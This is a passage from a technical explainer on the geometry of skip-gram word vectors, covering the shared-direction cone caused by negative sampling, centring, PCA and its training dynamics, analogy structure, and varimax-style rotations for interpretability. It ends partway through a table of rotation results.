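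In each training step, a real pair pulls its word and context vectors together with a weight of 1 − σ(w·c), and a noise pair pushes its vectors apart with a weight of σ(w·c). At the start of training all vectors are tiny, so every inner product is close to zero and every weight is close to 0.5. With five noise words per real pair, the pull has a weight of about 0.5 and the pushes have a total weight of about 2.5. Mimno and Thompson conclude that early training mostly drives the word vectors and context vectors into separate regions.

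A short calculation shows why the word vectors end up on the same side. Let a be the average word vector and b the average context vector, both weighted by how often training uses each word, and ignore for the moment which words occur together. In one step, a word vector then gains on average 0.5b from the real neighbour and loses 0.5kb to the noise words. The context vectors change in the same way, so

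change in a ∝ −(k − 1) b and change in b ∝ −(k − 1) a

The sum a + b shrinks under these rules, while the difference a − b grows exponentially. Suppose that along some direction a starts at 0.001 by chance and b starts at zero. The next steps make b negative, which increases a, which in turn makes b more negative. Training amplifies this small random difference until all word vectors share one direction and all context vectors share the opposite one. The random starting values determine where the cone points, but not how strong the effect is. With a single noise word, k − 1 is zero, and this early effect disappears.

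As the two sets separate, the inner products between them become negative. The noise pairs then push less and the real pairs pull more, until the forces balance. Mimno and Thompson tracked the average weights for two words and report that the pull converges toward five times the push, where five is the number of noise words.

| Word | Average pull of a real pair | Average push of a noise pair | Pull divided by push |
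|---|---|---|---|
| Any word, at the start | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| the | 0.581 | −0.182 | 3.2 |
| tuesday | 0.693 | −0.138 | 5.0 |

Only "tuesday" matches the stated ratio. For "the", a pull of 0.581 faces a total push of 0.91.

The ratio of five follows from the PMI formula. In the small corpus of the first section, "coffee" and "cup" formed 20 real pairs and 10 noise pairs, and the best inner product gave the pair a two-thirds probability of being real. Each real pair then pulls with a weight of one third and each noise pair pushes with a weight of two thirds, so both totals are 6.7. The same balance holds for every other context of "coffee". Since there are five times as many noise pairs as real pairs overall, the average pull is five times the average push. But this requires every inner product to reach its best value, which isn't possible in 50 dimensions. The forces on a word still cancel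 as vectors at the end of training, but the total weights of the pulls and pushes can differ because the context vectors differ in length and direction. The figure for "the" is therefore not evidence against the mechanism, but it shows that the fivefold rule is only approximate.

Mimno and Thompson tested the role of the noise words directly by varying their number from 1 to 15, training ten times from different random starts at each setting. The average inner product with the mean rose with the number of noise words, and the ten runs at each setting were indistinguishable. Windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 words widened the gap between frequent and rare words but left the pattern intact. More dimensions also moved the vectors toward the mean, though Mimno and Thompson consider this effect small compared with that of the noise words.

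The optimum of the training objective can also explain the cone. There, each inner product equals the PMI of the pair minus log k, so every product must sit below its PMI by the same amount. A single axis can lower them all. For k = 5, log k is 1.61. If every word vector has a coordinate of 1.27 on some axis and every context vector has −1.27, that axis lowers every inner product by 1.61 and leaves the other dimensions free to encode which words go together. For k = 15, the coordinates would be 1.65 and −1.65. Some offset may remain even with one noise word (k = 1), where log k is zero, because most pairs never occur in the text and training pushes their products below zero.

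This also suggests why GloVe has no such opposition. GloVe's target, as written out in *What the Vec?* (Allen, Balažević and Hospedales, 2018), subtracts a separately learned number for each word and each context, and these numbers can absorb a constant. GloVe also leaves out pairs that never occur, so nothing pushes their products down. The comparison on text8 cannot show which of these differences matters more.

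The original skip-gram objective, which turns the scores of all possible neighbours into probabilities, would not create the cone in this way either. Adding the same vector to every context vector changes all of a centre word's scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Negative sampling converts each pair's score to a probability separately, so the overall level of the scores matters.

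### Other accounts of the two sets of vectors

Assylbekov and Takhanov (2019) reach a different conclusion in *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions*. They assume that the word vectors scatter evenly around the origin and that a single orthogonal matrix turns each word's word vector into its context vector. PMI is symmetric, so "coffee" has the same PMI with "cup" as "cup" has with "coffee". From these assumptions, this symmetry and the statistics of random matrices, they derive that, for a suitable choice of axes, a context vector is the word vector with the signs of about half its coordinates reversed. A word vector and a context vector would then be about as likely to have a positive dot product as a negative one.

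The derivation assumes that the word vectors are scattered evenly, which the measurements above contradict. It also leaves out the constant log k, which the shared direction would supply. The two accounts can be combined if the shared direction is one of the reversed ones, because every context vector then points away from the word vectors along it. The word and context vectors would still agree along some of the remaining directions and be reversed along others.

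Assylbekov and Takhanov tested their result by training SGNS with each context vector set equal to the word vector, but with the signs of a fixed, random half or so of its coordinates reversed. This halves the number of parameters. On text8, the correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353 fell from 0.681 to 0.637, while accuracy on one set of analogies rose from 28.6 to 31.9 percent. Correlations on the other three similarity sets also fell, and the same happened on a larger corpus. They call the quality comparable, which seems fair for a model with half the parameters. However, the test shows only that the restriction does little harm to quality, not that ordinary training produces such reversals. The restricted model could also form a cone, by moving all word vectors along one of the reversed coordinates.

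The cone is a more serious problem for *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (Zhang, Liu and Biś, 2019), which describes the pulls and pushes of training as a competition between words. Its argument that training converges assumes that two context vectors can hardly ever point in the same direction, so that a step's side effects on other pairs cancel. The argument may still hold for the original skip-gram objective, because a component common to all context vectors drops out of the gradient. With negative sampling, that component remains, and the side effects can add up.

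The vectors in modern language models also share a direction, but the reasons seem to be partly different. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reviews earlier work that attributes the effect to rare and unused tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads), whose vectors training keeps pushing the same way. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) argues that the optimiser Adam contributes through its second moment, the running average of squared gradients that it uses to scale each step. The size of the effect also varies widely between models. Among six large models in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), it was about 60 times as large in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next model. A shared direction in another network is therefore not evidence that it has the same cause as in SGNS.

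### What centring changes

Centring means subtracting the mean vector μ from every word vector. On an axis with direction u, this subtracts the same number, u·μ, from every word's coordinate. The order of the words stays the same, so a given axis is as readable after centring as before.

Subtracting the mean changes which axes a method finds. Without this step, a method that looks for the direction with the largest squared coordinates would find a first axis that points roughly at the mean. That axis would describe what all words have in common instead of how they differ. In Mu and Viswanath's Wikipedia skip-gram vectors, the mean alone accounts for up to 29 percent of the total squared length, while an average direction out of 300 accounts for a third of a percent. PCA and ICA both describe variation around the mean, so their standard versions begin by subtracting it.

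Centring also changes cosines. Suppose two unrelated words have vectors of the average length, 2.32, each the sum of the shared component, of length 1.25, and an individual component. If the individual components are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the words is about 0.29, entirely because of the shared component, and centring reduces it to 0. If the individual components point in exactly opposite directions, the cosine is −0.42 before centring and −1 after. Two words whose raw SGNS vectors have a cosine of 0.3 may therefore have nothing in common.

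Scores on similarity tests barely reflect this geometry. Mimno and Thompson compared their vectors with human ratings on SimLex-999 and on MEN, a set of 3,000 word pairs. They also tried reversing the sign of every coordinate whose average was negative, then setting all remaining negative values to zero.

| Vectors | SimLex-999 | MEN |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.283 | 0.556 |
| Negative values set to zero | 0.276 | 0.542 |
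| Mean subtracted | 0.271 | 0.575 |

With 999 pairs, a rank correlation has a sampling error of about 0.03, so the SimLex differences are small, even considering that all three versions were tested on the same pairs. Mimno and Thompson leave open why the cone does so little harm. This is probably partly because these tests use only the order of the cosines, and a shared component raises most cosines by similar amounts.

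A cloud of vectors that lies off to one side of the origin has mostly positive coordinates on almost any set of axes, if we choose the sign of each axis to suit. If we rotated the vectors at random and repeated the procedure, we should get much the same result. Mostly positive coordinates alone therefore don't show that each axis measures the amount of some ingredient, with 0.8 meaning a lot of it and 0 meaning none.

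Removing more than the mean gives larger gains. Mu and Viswanath also removed the two or three directions of greatest variance, and the correlation on SimLex-999 rose from 0.442 to 0.451 for the Google News vectors and from 0.408 to 0.450 for GloVe. Analogy scores barely changed. Mu and Viswanath suggest this is because solving an analogy involves subtracting one word vector from another, which already cancels whatever the two share.

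The mean to subtract can also be weighted. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) weights each word by its frequency in the text, so that "the" counts far more than an obscure surname. In two comparisons on sentence-level tasks, the weighted mean scored 52.25 against 45.17 for the plain mean, and 58.84 against 55.85. Sentences consist mostly of frequent words, so the weighted mean is close to the centre of the word vectors these tasks use. Ranking the whole vocabulary along an axis counts every word once, so the plain mean is the natural choice there.

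Subtracting either mean removes only part of what training adds for reasons other than meaning. Centring removes the part of the offset that all words share, but words still differ in how far they lie along the shared direction. Mu and Viswanath found that, even after centring, a word's coordinates on the two directions of greatest variance depend visibly on its frequency. A method that looks for large variance may therefore find an axis that separates common words from rare ones before it finds any that separate topics.

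## Reading the vectors along their principal directions

Training does not determine how the vectors are rotated, so a reader can choose the axes afterwards. In PCA, the first axis is the direction along which the word vectors vary most, and each later axis is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until there are as many axes as dimensions. Changing the axes changes the vectors' coordinates but not the distances between them.

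### How PCA chooses its axes

Put the word vectors into a matrix W, with one row for each of n words and one column for each of d dimensions, and subtract the mean vector from every row. The singular value decomposition then writes

W = UΣVᵀ

where U and V again have perpendicular columns of length 1, and Σ has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal. The columns of V are the principal directions. The words' coordinates on these new axes are WV = UΣ, and the variance along axis k is σₖ²/n.

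Rotating all vectors by an orthogonal matrix Q changes the decomposition to UΣ(QᵀV)ᵀ. Only the last factor changes, so the coordinates UΣ stay the same. PCA therefore removes the ambiguity that training leaves, except for the sign of each axis.

If four words have the vectors (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), both coordinates have a variance of 2.5. PCA rotates the axes by 45 degrees, which changes the variances to 4.5 and 0.5. This is the only pair of perpendicular axes PCA can choose, because the first axis must have the largest possible variance. But for the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the variance is 0.5 in every direction, so any pair of perpendicular axes meets that requirement.

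Nearly equal variances cause almost the same trouble as exactly equal ones, which never occur in real data. If two axes have variances of 4.5 and 0.5, and a second training run adds a covariance of 0.1 between them, the first principal direction turns by 1.4 degrees. If the variances are 1.0 and 0.9, the same covariance turns it by 32 degrees.

Stretching the space changes which direction has the most variance, so PCA cannot undo a stretch. It therefore relies on training to keep the word vectors and context vectors balanced. Small training steps from small starting values do this. When the vectors are balanced, their principal directions (without centring) match the singular directions of the table of inner products, which the loss determines.

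### Russian word vectors before and after rotation

Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, tested how well this works on Russian. He scaled every word vector to length 1 and rotated the vectors by V. He did not centre them, so his procedure differs slightly from standard PCA.

To test whether the same axes reappear after retraining, he trained two 100-dimensional skip-gram models with the same settings on the Russian Wikipedia. He used fastText, a successor to word2vec that also uses the letter sequences inside words. For each axis he pooled the 50 highest and 50 lowest words, because an axis's sign is arbitrary, and counted the words shared by the two runs' pools. The overlap was much larger for the first principal axes than for the original ones, and the first principal axes kept nearly the same rank in both runs. Among the lower-ranked axes, the singular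 values were very close together and the axes could no longer be matched with confidence, as expected from the calculation above.

Zobnin also proposed a measure of how interpretable an axis is. For axis k it adds up, over all pairs of words i and j,

Wᵢₖ · Wⱼₖ · (wᵢ·wⱼ)

where Wᵢₖ is the coordinate of word i on the axis and wᵢ is its whole vector. The sum is large if words with similar vectors also have similar coordinates on this axis. He proves that its total over all axes stays the same under any rotation. A rotation can make some axes better only by making others worse.

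The measure equals σₖ⁴ on the kth principal axis. In the example with four words, both original axes score 164, while the principal axes score 324 and 4. The first principal axis scores highest because of how the measure is defined, so its high score isn't evidence that a person could read it. The measure also calculates similarity from the vectors themselves. Zobnin did not run a word intrusion test, and he recommends comparing his measure with human judgements.

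That leaves the lists of words he produced for several published models. The clearest case for skip-gram is the Russian Distributional Thesaurus, whose vectors come from a corpus of books. Its second axis has "activity", "various" and "consequently" at one end and "turned round", "whispered" and "looked back" at the other, which looks like a contrast between formal prose and fiction. The third separates conversational language ("I want", "I understand") from descriptions of places ("walls", "on the right", "columns"). By the sixth axis, one end already contains four separate clusters of words, about objects, computers, the analysis of models, and clients.

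In other models he found axes for surnames, fairy-tale characters, grammatical cases, and words from Wikipedia's discussion pages. He describes one family, RusVectōrēs, only as word2vec, which could mean skip-gram or CBOW. The lists support his claim that the first axes are readable, but only one person inspected them, and some of the themes are peculiarities of the corpus.

### What training learns first

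There is a theoretical reason to expect something meaningful in the directions of greatest variance. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified the SGNS loss until they could solve the whole course of training on paper. They replaced the logarithms in the loss by the first terms of their Taylor series around an inner product of zero,

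−log σ(x) ≈ log 2 − x/2 + x²/8

and made two further changes. Each word has a single vector, which serves as both word vector and context vector. And they weighted the pairs so that every cell of the table counts equally, whereas ordinary SGNS gives more weight to frequent pairs.

With these changes, the loss is proportional to the sum of squared differences between the inner products and a target table,

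M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [½ (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))]

plus a constant. The numerator measures how far the two words depart from independence, and the denominator makes this a relative departure. For the small "coffee" corpus of the first section, the targets are:

| Context word | Observed pairs | Expected pairs | PMI | Target M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 20 | 2 | 2.30 | 1.64 |
| the | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
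| said | 2 | 8 | −1.39 | −1.20 |
| engine | 0 | 3 | −∞ | −2 |

M and PMI are almost equal near zero. But M always lies between −2 and 2, so it stays finite even for pairs that never occur.

By a standard result, the best solution in d dimensions then consists of the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers, one per word, that M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Any rotation of this solution is equally good. Apart from centring, the principal axes of the trained vectors are these eigenvectors.

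The theory also gives the order in which they appear. Let p be the sum of all words' squared coordinates along one eigenvector's axis, and λ the eigenvalue. If the starting vectors already line up with the eigenvectors, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = p (λ − p)

It grows exponentially while it is small and levels off at λ. From a starting value p₀, it takes about (1/λ) · log(λ/p₀) units of time to reach half of λ. With p₀ = 0.0001, a direction with eigenvalue 10 needs 1.2 units, one with eigenvalue 5 needs 2.2, and one with eigenvalue 1 needs 9.2. When the second is halfway up, the first has finished growing and the third is still below a thousandth of its final size. Training therefore adds directions one after another, in order of decreasing variance.

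In practice, the starting vectors are random and aren't aligned with any particular directions. Karkada and colleagues derive that, as the starting values shrink towards zero, training follows the same course as it would from aligned vectors, except for a rotation of the coordinates. They expect a rigorous proof is possible but don't give one. On this account, stopping training early has the same effect as using fewer dimensions. Both limit how many directions the vectors contain, without changing which ones come first.

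To compare the theory with real SGNS, they trained both versions on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia, with 200 dimensions and the 10,000 most frequent words. These are some of the words closest to the principal directions:

| Direction in SGNS | SGNS | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | jones, scott, gary, frank | tom, jones, david, frank |
| 2 | government, council, national, established | government, council, establishment, appointed |
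| 3 | adjacent, located, built, surface | bay, adjacent, located, north |
| 11 | combat, enemy, offensive, deployed | offensive, combat, war, artillery |
| 100 | il, northern, di, worker | doctor, bar, lives, disc |

The military theme is the tenth direction in the simplified model. The first three directions correspond to biography, government and geography, all common subjects on Wikipedia. By the hundredth direction, neither list has a recognisable theme.

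The two versions also did about equally well on standard tests. The other columns come from fitting a table directly by least squares. In the positive PMI table, negative values are set to zero.

| Test | SGNS | Simplified model | Fit to M | Fit to positive PMI | Fit to PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies, percent correct | 68.0 | 65.1 | 66.3 | 50.6 | 8.4 |
| MEN, correlation with ratings | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.740 | 0.448 |
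| WordSim-353, correlation with ratings | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.221 |

The fit to PMI fails because least squares mainly fits the extremely negative values of pairs that rarely or never occur. M has nearly the same values as PMI for ordinary pairs but limits how negative the others can be. M and positive PMI differ little in their similarity scores but more in their analogy scores and principal directions.

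Karkada and colleagues also added the simplifications to SGNS separately. The Taylor approximation hardly changed how the directions grew, while the equal weighting produced the clean separation into steps. In the simplified model, the directions grow exactly one after another. In ordinary SGNS they mix somewhat as they grow, but this description is still a good approximation.

The main comparison used one noise word per real pair, which avoids the shift by log k. With more noise words, SGNS handles the shift by moving word vectors and context vectors to opposite sides of the origin, which a model with one vector per word cannot do. The theory therefore leaves out the part of the cone that comes from extra noise words. Centring removes most of that part, so the omission probably matters less for PCA than for describing the raw vectors.

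### Why differences between words line up

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model to explain why "king" minus "man" would be nearly the same vector as "queen" minus "woman" if training keeps the largest eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table. In the model, every word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or common and male or female, and each attribute independently affects which words occur together.

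In the simplest version, half of all words have each attribute, and every combination of attributes exists as a word. Write a₁ for a word's value on the first attribute, +1 or −1, and b₁ for another word's value. The ratio of the observed to the expected frequency of the pair is a product with one factor per attribute,

(1 + s₁a₁b₁)(1 + s₂a₂b₂) …

where s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute. Two words that agree on an attribute occur together more often, and two that disagree occur together less often.

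PMI is the logarithm of this product, so it is a sum with one term per attribute. Each term equals a constant plus γ·ab, where γ = ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)]. The vectors that reproduce these values have one coordinate per attribute, ±√γ, and possibly one more for the constant. If royalty has strength 0.8 and sex 0.5, the coordinates are:

| Word | Royal | Male |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| man | −1.05 | 0.74 |
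| queen | 1.05 | −0.74 |
| woman | −1.05 | −0.74 |

"King" minus "man" and "queen" minus "woman" are both (2.10, 0). The analogy is exact because changing one attribute moves every word by the same amount.

With this model, Korchinski and colleagues account for four earlier observations about word vectors.

- The largest eigenvectors of co-occurrence tables separate aspects of meaning. In the model, the eigenvectors of the PMI table are the attributes themselves, apart from the one for the constant.
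- Analogies improve as the vectors gain dimensions, and then level off. Each new dimension adds an attribute until all of them are in.
- Analogies work better with the logarithm of the ratio than with the ratio itself. Multiplying out the raw product gives a term s₁s₂ · a₁a₂ · b₁b₂, and with it an extra coordinate for "royal times male". This coordinate is +1 for "king" and "woman" and −1 for "man" and "queen" (up to scale), so king − man + woman comes to 3, while "queen" has −1. The logarithm turns the product into a sum and the extra coordinate disappears.
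- Analogies survive even if one deletes every direct co-occurrence of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". With eight attributes there are 256 words and 65,536 cells in the table, and only 256 cells belong to pairs that differ in sex alone. The eigenvectors depend on all the other cells too, so they barely change.

The result does not depend much on the false assumption that every combination of attributes exists as a word. In a version with twelve attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15 percent of the words, which removes over 97 percent of the table, and added random noise to the rest. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had twelve dimensions.

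They also tested the predictions on Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and the 19,544 analogy questions used for word2vec. The logarithm did better than the raw ratio, and removing the paired words did little damage. They added 0.01 before taking logarithms to avoid infinities. The vectors came from factorising tables rather than from SGNS training, so the explanation applies to SGNS only to the extent that SGNS finds similar eigenvectors. The model also doesn't account for words with several meanings, such as "bank", or for attributes arranged in a hierarchy.

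Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, follow the alignment of such differences during training. They study networks that learn from labelled examples, so the result is a parallel to SGNS and does not describe it directly. In their two-layer linear model, the final cosine between two differences for the same attribute is

(1 − r) / (1 + r), with r = √(ν₁ν₂)

Here ν₁ is the ratio of the strength of the two attributes' product to the strength of the attribute in question in the inputs, and ν₂ is the same ratio in the targets. If both ratios are 0.25, the cosine ends at 0.6. It reaches 1 only if the product is absent from the inputs or the targets. As in Korchinski's model, the differences are not parallel when the effect of one attribute depends on the other.

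### Months, years and places

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extend both lines of work to concepts that vary continuously, such as time of year, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They found that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. For example, January and March are related in roughly the same way as June and August.

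If this holds exactly, the months' coordinates come in pairs of a cosine and a sine. Numbering the months m from 1 to 12, the first pair is

a · cos(2πm/12) and a · sin(2πm/12)

which places the months on a circle. Both coordinates have the same variance, so this is a real case in which PCA cannot fix the axes. The first axis might run from January to July, or from April to October, and small irregularities in the text would decide. Either axis looks readable on its own, but the concept is the circle.

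The vectors for historical years form an open curve. The first principal axis orders the years from early to late. The second has the earliest and latest years at one end and the middle years at the other. Along further axes, the coordinates oscillate faster from year to year and have less variance. The second axis only describes how the curve bends, but a person reading it might look for something the earliest and latest years have in common.

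Karkada and colleagues also deleted all co-occurrences between months from a table for 25,000 words and computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions. Surprisingly, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (The researchers left out May, presumably because "may" is usually a verb.) Other seasonal words supply the missing information, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". The same explanation applies to the deleted analogy pairs, with an attribute in place of a season.

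These analyses apply PCA to the months or the years alone. The principal axes of a whole vocabulary also depend on all the other words, so the circle of twelve months may not appear on any single pair of axes.

### When one axis mixes several concepts

The training theory justifies using PCA better than convention does. In the simplified model, training learns each principal direction as a unit, and real SGNS comes close to this. But one of these directions can still combine several concepts.

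In Korchinski's model, each principal axis is exactly one attribute, provided that the attributes have different strengths and are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Either condition can fail. Suppose royal words are more often male than female, with a correlation of 0.3 between the two attributes. With the strengths used above, the first principal axis lies 20 degrees away from royalty, towards maleness. If the two attributes were equally strong, it would lie 45 degrees away, halfway between them, for any positive correlation. The second axis must be perpendicular to the first, so it is also a mixture.

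The experiments on Wikipedia show this kind of mixing. Karkada and colleagues took about 30 word pairs for each grammatical or semantic relation, such as "went" and "going", and examined the difference between the two vectors in each pair. The average difference was concentrated on a handful of the leading principal directions rather than on a single one. For this pair of verb forms, several of those directions were related to history or change over time. The space may therefore contain a readable axis for tense, but PCA divides it among several axes, each of which also carries other information.

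Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) report in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* that models trained to predict the next word also learn directions with larger singular values earlier in training. In a small artificial dataset about organisms, the first direction separates plants from animals. The second separates mammals from other animals, but among the descriptions of plants it separates growing roots from reproducing with pollen. The second direction thus encodes two unrelated contrasts, and which one applies depends on the value along the first direction. Zhao and Thrampoulidis find that single directions often have no meaning a person can name, while combinations of signs on several directions identify clear categories, such as "mammal".

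Ordering by variance causes a separate problem because it favours contrasts that involve many words. Suppose a theme such as chess gives 100 of 10,000 words a coordinate of 1 and all others 0. Its variance is about 0.01. A vague contrast that puts half the vocabulary at 0.3 and the other half at −0.3 has a variance of 0.09. PCA therefore ranks the vague contrast above the chess axis, even though the chess axis would be easy to read because its top words all belong together.

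Narrow themes therefore tend to fall among the later directions, where the variances are close together and PCA barely distinguishes one choice of axes from another. The unreadable hundredth direction in the Wikipedia vectors may be a mixture of several readable ones. Variance cannot separate them, but the chess axis differs from most mixtures in that nearly all its coordinates are zero and a few are large.

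## Rotating the axes with methods from factor analysis

Psychologists had the same problem with questionnaires long before anyone trained word vectors. Factor analysis assumes that people's answers to many questions reflect a few underlying traits, called factors. It gives each question one number per factor, called a loading. As with SGNS, the fit does not determine the rotation, and the loadings are usually hard to interpret at first. Psychologists therefore rotate the axes until most loadings are close to zero and a few are large. If we replace questions with words and factors with axes, the same procedure should find the chess axis that PCA misses.

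### Simple structure

*Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (Park, Bak and Oh, 2017) gives the example of a survey about engineering, in which some questions are about skill at solving problems and others are about interest in the subject.

| Question | Before: factor 1 | Before: factor 2 | After: factor 1 | After: factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared to think up solutions | 0.784 | −0.392 | 0.861 | 0.157 |
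| Prepared to plan how to carry them out | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.888 | 0.146 |
| Enjoys solving engineering problems | 0.660 | 0.630 | 0.149 | 0.901 |
| Finds engineering fascinating | 0.669 | 0.627 | 0.158 | 0.906 |

Before rotation, every question loads heavily on the first factor. After a rotation of about 37 degrees, the first factor reflects skill and the second reflects interest.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone called this pattern simple structure. *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Browne, 2001) lists Thurstone's five rules for it. Each question should have a zero on at least one factor, and each factor should have at least as many zeros as there are factors. Under the other three rules, any two factors should have few questions in common. Before computers, researchers rotated the axes by hand, which could take months, and their expectations could easily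 influence the result.

In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Rohe and Zeng (2020) argue that a rotation can reveal something about the data unless the factors are normally distributed. They are answering critics who objected that it can't, because it doesn't change the fit. Among independent variables, only normal ones with equal variances look the same after every rotation. With any other distribution, the data retain information about the original axes, and ICA relies on this too.

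Varimax, the most popular rotation method, finds those axes if the factors have heavier tails than a normal distribution. The usual measure of tail weight is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution, and Rohe and Zeng prove that it is higher for any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time. The chess theme from the previous section, which involves only 1 percent of the words, has a kurtosis of about 98. The vague contrast that PCA ranked above it has a kurtosis of 1, so varimax favours the chess axis.

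### The Crawford-Ferguson criterion

Crawford and Ferguson (1970), in *A General Rotation Criterion and Its Use in Orthogonal Rotation*, combined several rotation methods into one formula. Write λᵢⱼ for the coordinate of word i on axis j. The method looks for the rotation that minimises

f = (1 − κ) · R + κ · C

R = Σ λᵢⱼ² λᵢₗ², over all words i and all pairs of different axes j and l

C = Σ λᵢⱼ² λₕⱼ², over all axes j and all pairs of different words i and h

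The row term R is zero if every word has at most one nonzero coordinate. The column term C is zero if every axis has at most one word with a nonzero coordinate. The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. With n words and d axes, the named methods are:

| Method | κ | κ for 306,491 words and 300 axes |
|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | 0 | 0 |
| Varimax | 1/n | 0.0000033 |
| Parsimax | (d − 1)/(n + d − 2) | 0.00097 |
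| Factor parsimony | 1 | 1 |

The last column uses the size of Park and colleagues' table of word vectors, which has about a thousand times as many pairs of words on the same axis as pairs of axes for the same word. Parsimax sets κ to compensate for this difference. Park and colleagues print a κ of 0.0001 for parsimax, about a tenth of what their formula gives.

Suppose "coffee" has the vector (1, 1) and "engine" has (1, −1). Every squared coordinate is 1, so each word contributes 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 to the row term, and R = 4. Each axis also contributes 2 to the column term, so C = 4. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives "coffee" the coordinates (1.41, 0) and "engine" (0, 1.41). Every product now contains a zero, so R and C are both zero, and this rotation is the best one for any κ. The vectors still have length 1.41, and the angle between them is still 90 degrees.

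The two terms can also conflict. If "tea" has the same vector as "coffee", (1, 1), the same rotation moves both words to (1.41, 0). R falls from 4 to 0, but C rises from 4 to 8 because both words are now on one axis. The rotated version scores better under quartimax, which leaves out C, but worse under factor parsimony. Varimax and parsimax, which both have κ = ½ for two words and two axes, score the two versions equally.

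With orthogonal rotations, the formula simplifies. A word's squared coordinates always add up to its squared length, so minimising f is the same as maximising

Σ λᵢⱼ⁴ − κ · Σ Sⱼ²

where the first sum covers all words and axes, and Sⱼ is the sum of squared coordinates on axis j. The fourth powers reward a few large coordinates over many medium ones: (1, 1) gives 2, while (1.41, 0) gives 4. The second sum penalises rotations that concentrate too much on one axis. For κ = 1/n, the whole expression is n times the variance of the squared coordinates on each axis, added up over the axes, which is where varimax gets its name.

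Crawford and Ferguson showed how κ affects the rotation of four factors from 24 psychological tests. Quartimax produced one dominant factor with a variance of 6.25, while the next largest had 2.06. With varimax, the four variances ranged from 2.36 to 3.50. They recommend parsimax for researchers who are confident about the number of factors, and varimax for those who are not. This would favour varimax for SGNS, since the 300 dimensions are chosen before training and are not an estimate of how many themes the text contains.

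The varimax criterion works less well when concepts overlap. Its ideal is a single nonzero coordinate for each word, but "queen" should have a large value on axes for royalty, for women and for singular nouns. Browne describes a test in which Thurstone started with three basic measurements of 30 imaginary boxes and calculated 26 further quantities from them. Only three of the 26 depended on a single measurement, and varimax failed to recover the basic measurements.

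Varimax can even produce the wrong axes when a concept divides the vocabulary evenly. In the model by Korchinski and colleagues, every word is either royal or common and either male or female. If royalty and sex had equal strengths, "king" would be at (1, 1), "queen" at (1, −1), "man" at (−1, 1) and "woman" at (−1, −1). The fourth powers of these coordinates add up to 8, but after a 45-degree turn they add up to 16, so varimax produces one axis with "king" and "woman" at its ends and another with "queen" and "man". PCA cannot distinguish between these two sets of axes, but it would find the right ones if royalty and sex had clearly different strengths. Varimax is thus better suited to narrow topics than to contrasts that apply to every word.

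### Orthogonal and oblique rotation

An orthogonal rotation keeps the axes perpendicular, which doesn't suit correlated concepts. An oblique rotation lets each axis turn separately. With 300 axes, this roughly doubles the number of free parameters, from 44,850 to 89,700. (The name is misleading, since an oblique rotation isn't a rotation in the geometric sense.)

Two word vectors of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart can have the coordinates (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). Perpendicular axes can't line up with both vectors, so at least one vector will have two nonzero coordinates. An oblique rotation can line up one axis with each vector, which simplifies their coordinates to (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the cosine calculated from these new coordinates in the usual way is 0 instead of 0.5, so the words appear less similar than before.

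Browne considers oblique rotation more appropriate for most practical work in psychology, because correlated traits are more realistic.

### Rotating skip-gram vectors

Park and colleagues trained SGNS on the English Wikipedia of January 2017, which contained 1,676 million words after light cleaning. They dropped words that occurred fewer than 50 times, which left a vocabulary of 306,491, and used 300 dimensions, a window of five and five noise words per real pair. They also trained GloVe vectors on the same text, and applied orthogonal and oblique versions of all four methods in the table above to both sets of vectors.

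For comparison, they included sparse overcomplete vectors, which rewrite each word vector as a combination of a few directions from a list of 3,000.

A word intrusion test with people would have taken too much work for thousands of axes, so they used an automatic version, the distance ratio. For each axis, they took the five words with the highest coordinates and added an intruder from the lower half of the ranking that was also in the top tenth on another axis. They then divided the intruder's mean distance to the top words by the top words' mean distance to one another. The distance between two words is 1 minus their cosine. If the top words have an average cosine of 0.6 with one another and 0.1 with the intruder, the ratio is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the intruder doesn't stand out. The overall score combines all axes, with three intruders drawn for each.

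Before rotation, the skip-gram vectors scored 1.258 and the GloVe vectors 1.095. The sparse overcomplete vectors scored lower, at 1.089 for skip-gram and 1.050 for GloVe. The rotated vectors scored as follows:

| Method | Skip-gram, orthogonal | Skip-gram, oblique | GloVe, orthogonal | GloVe, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | 1.479 | 1.385 | 1.248 | 1.225 |
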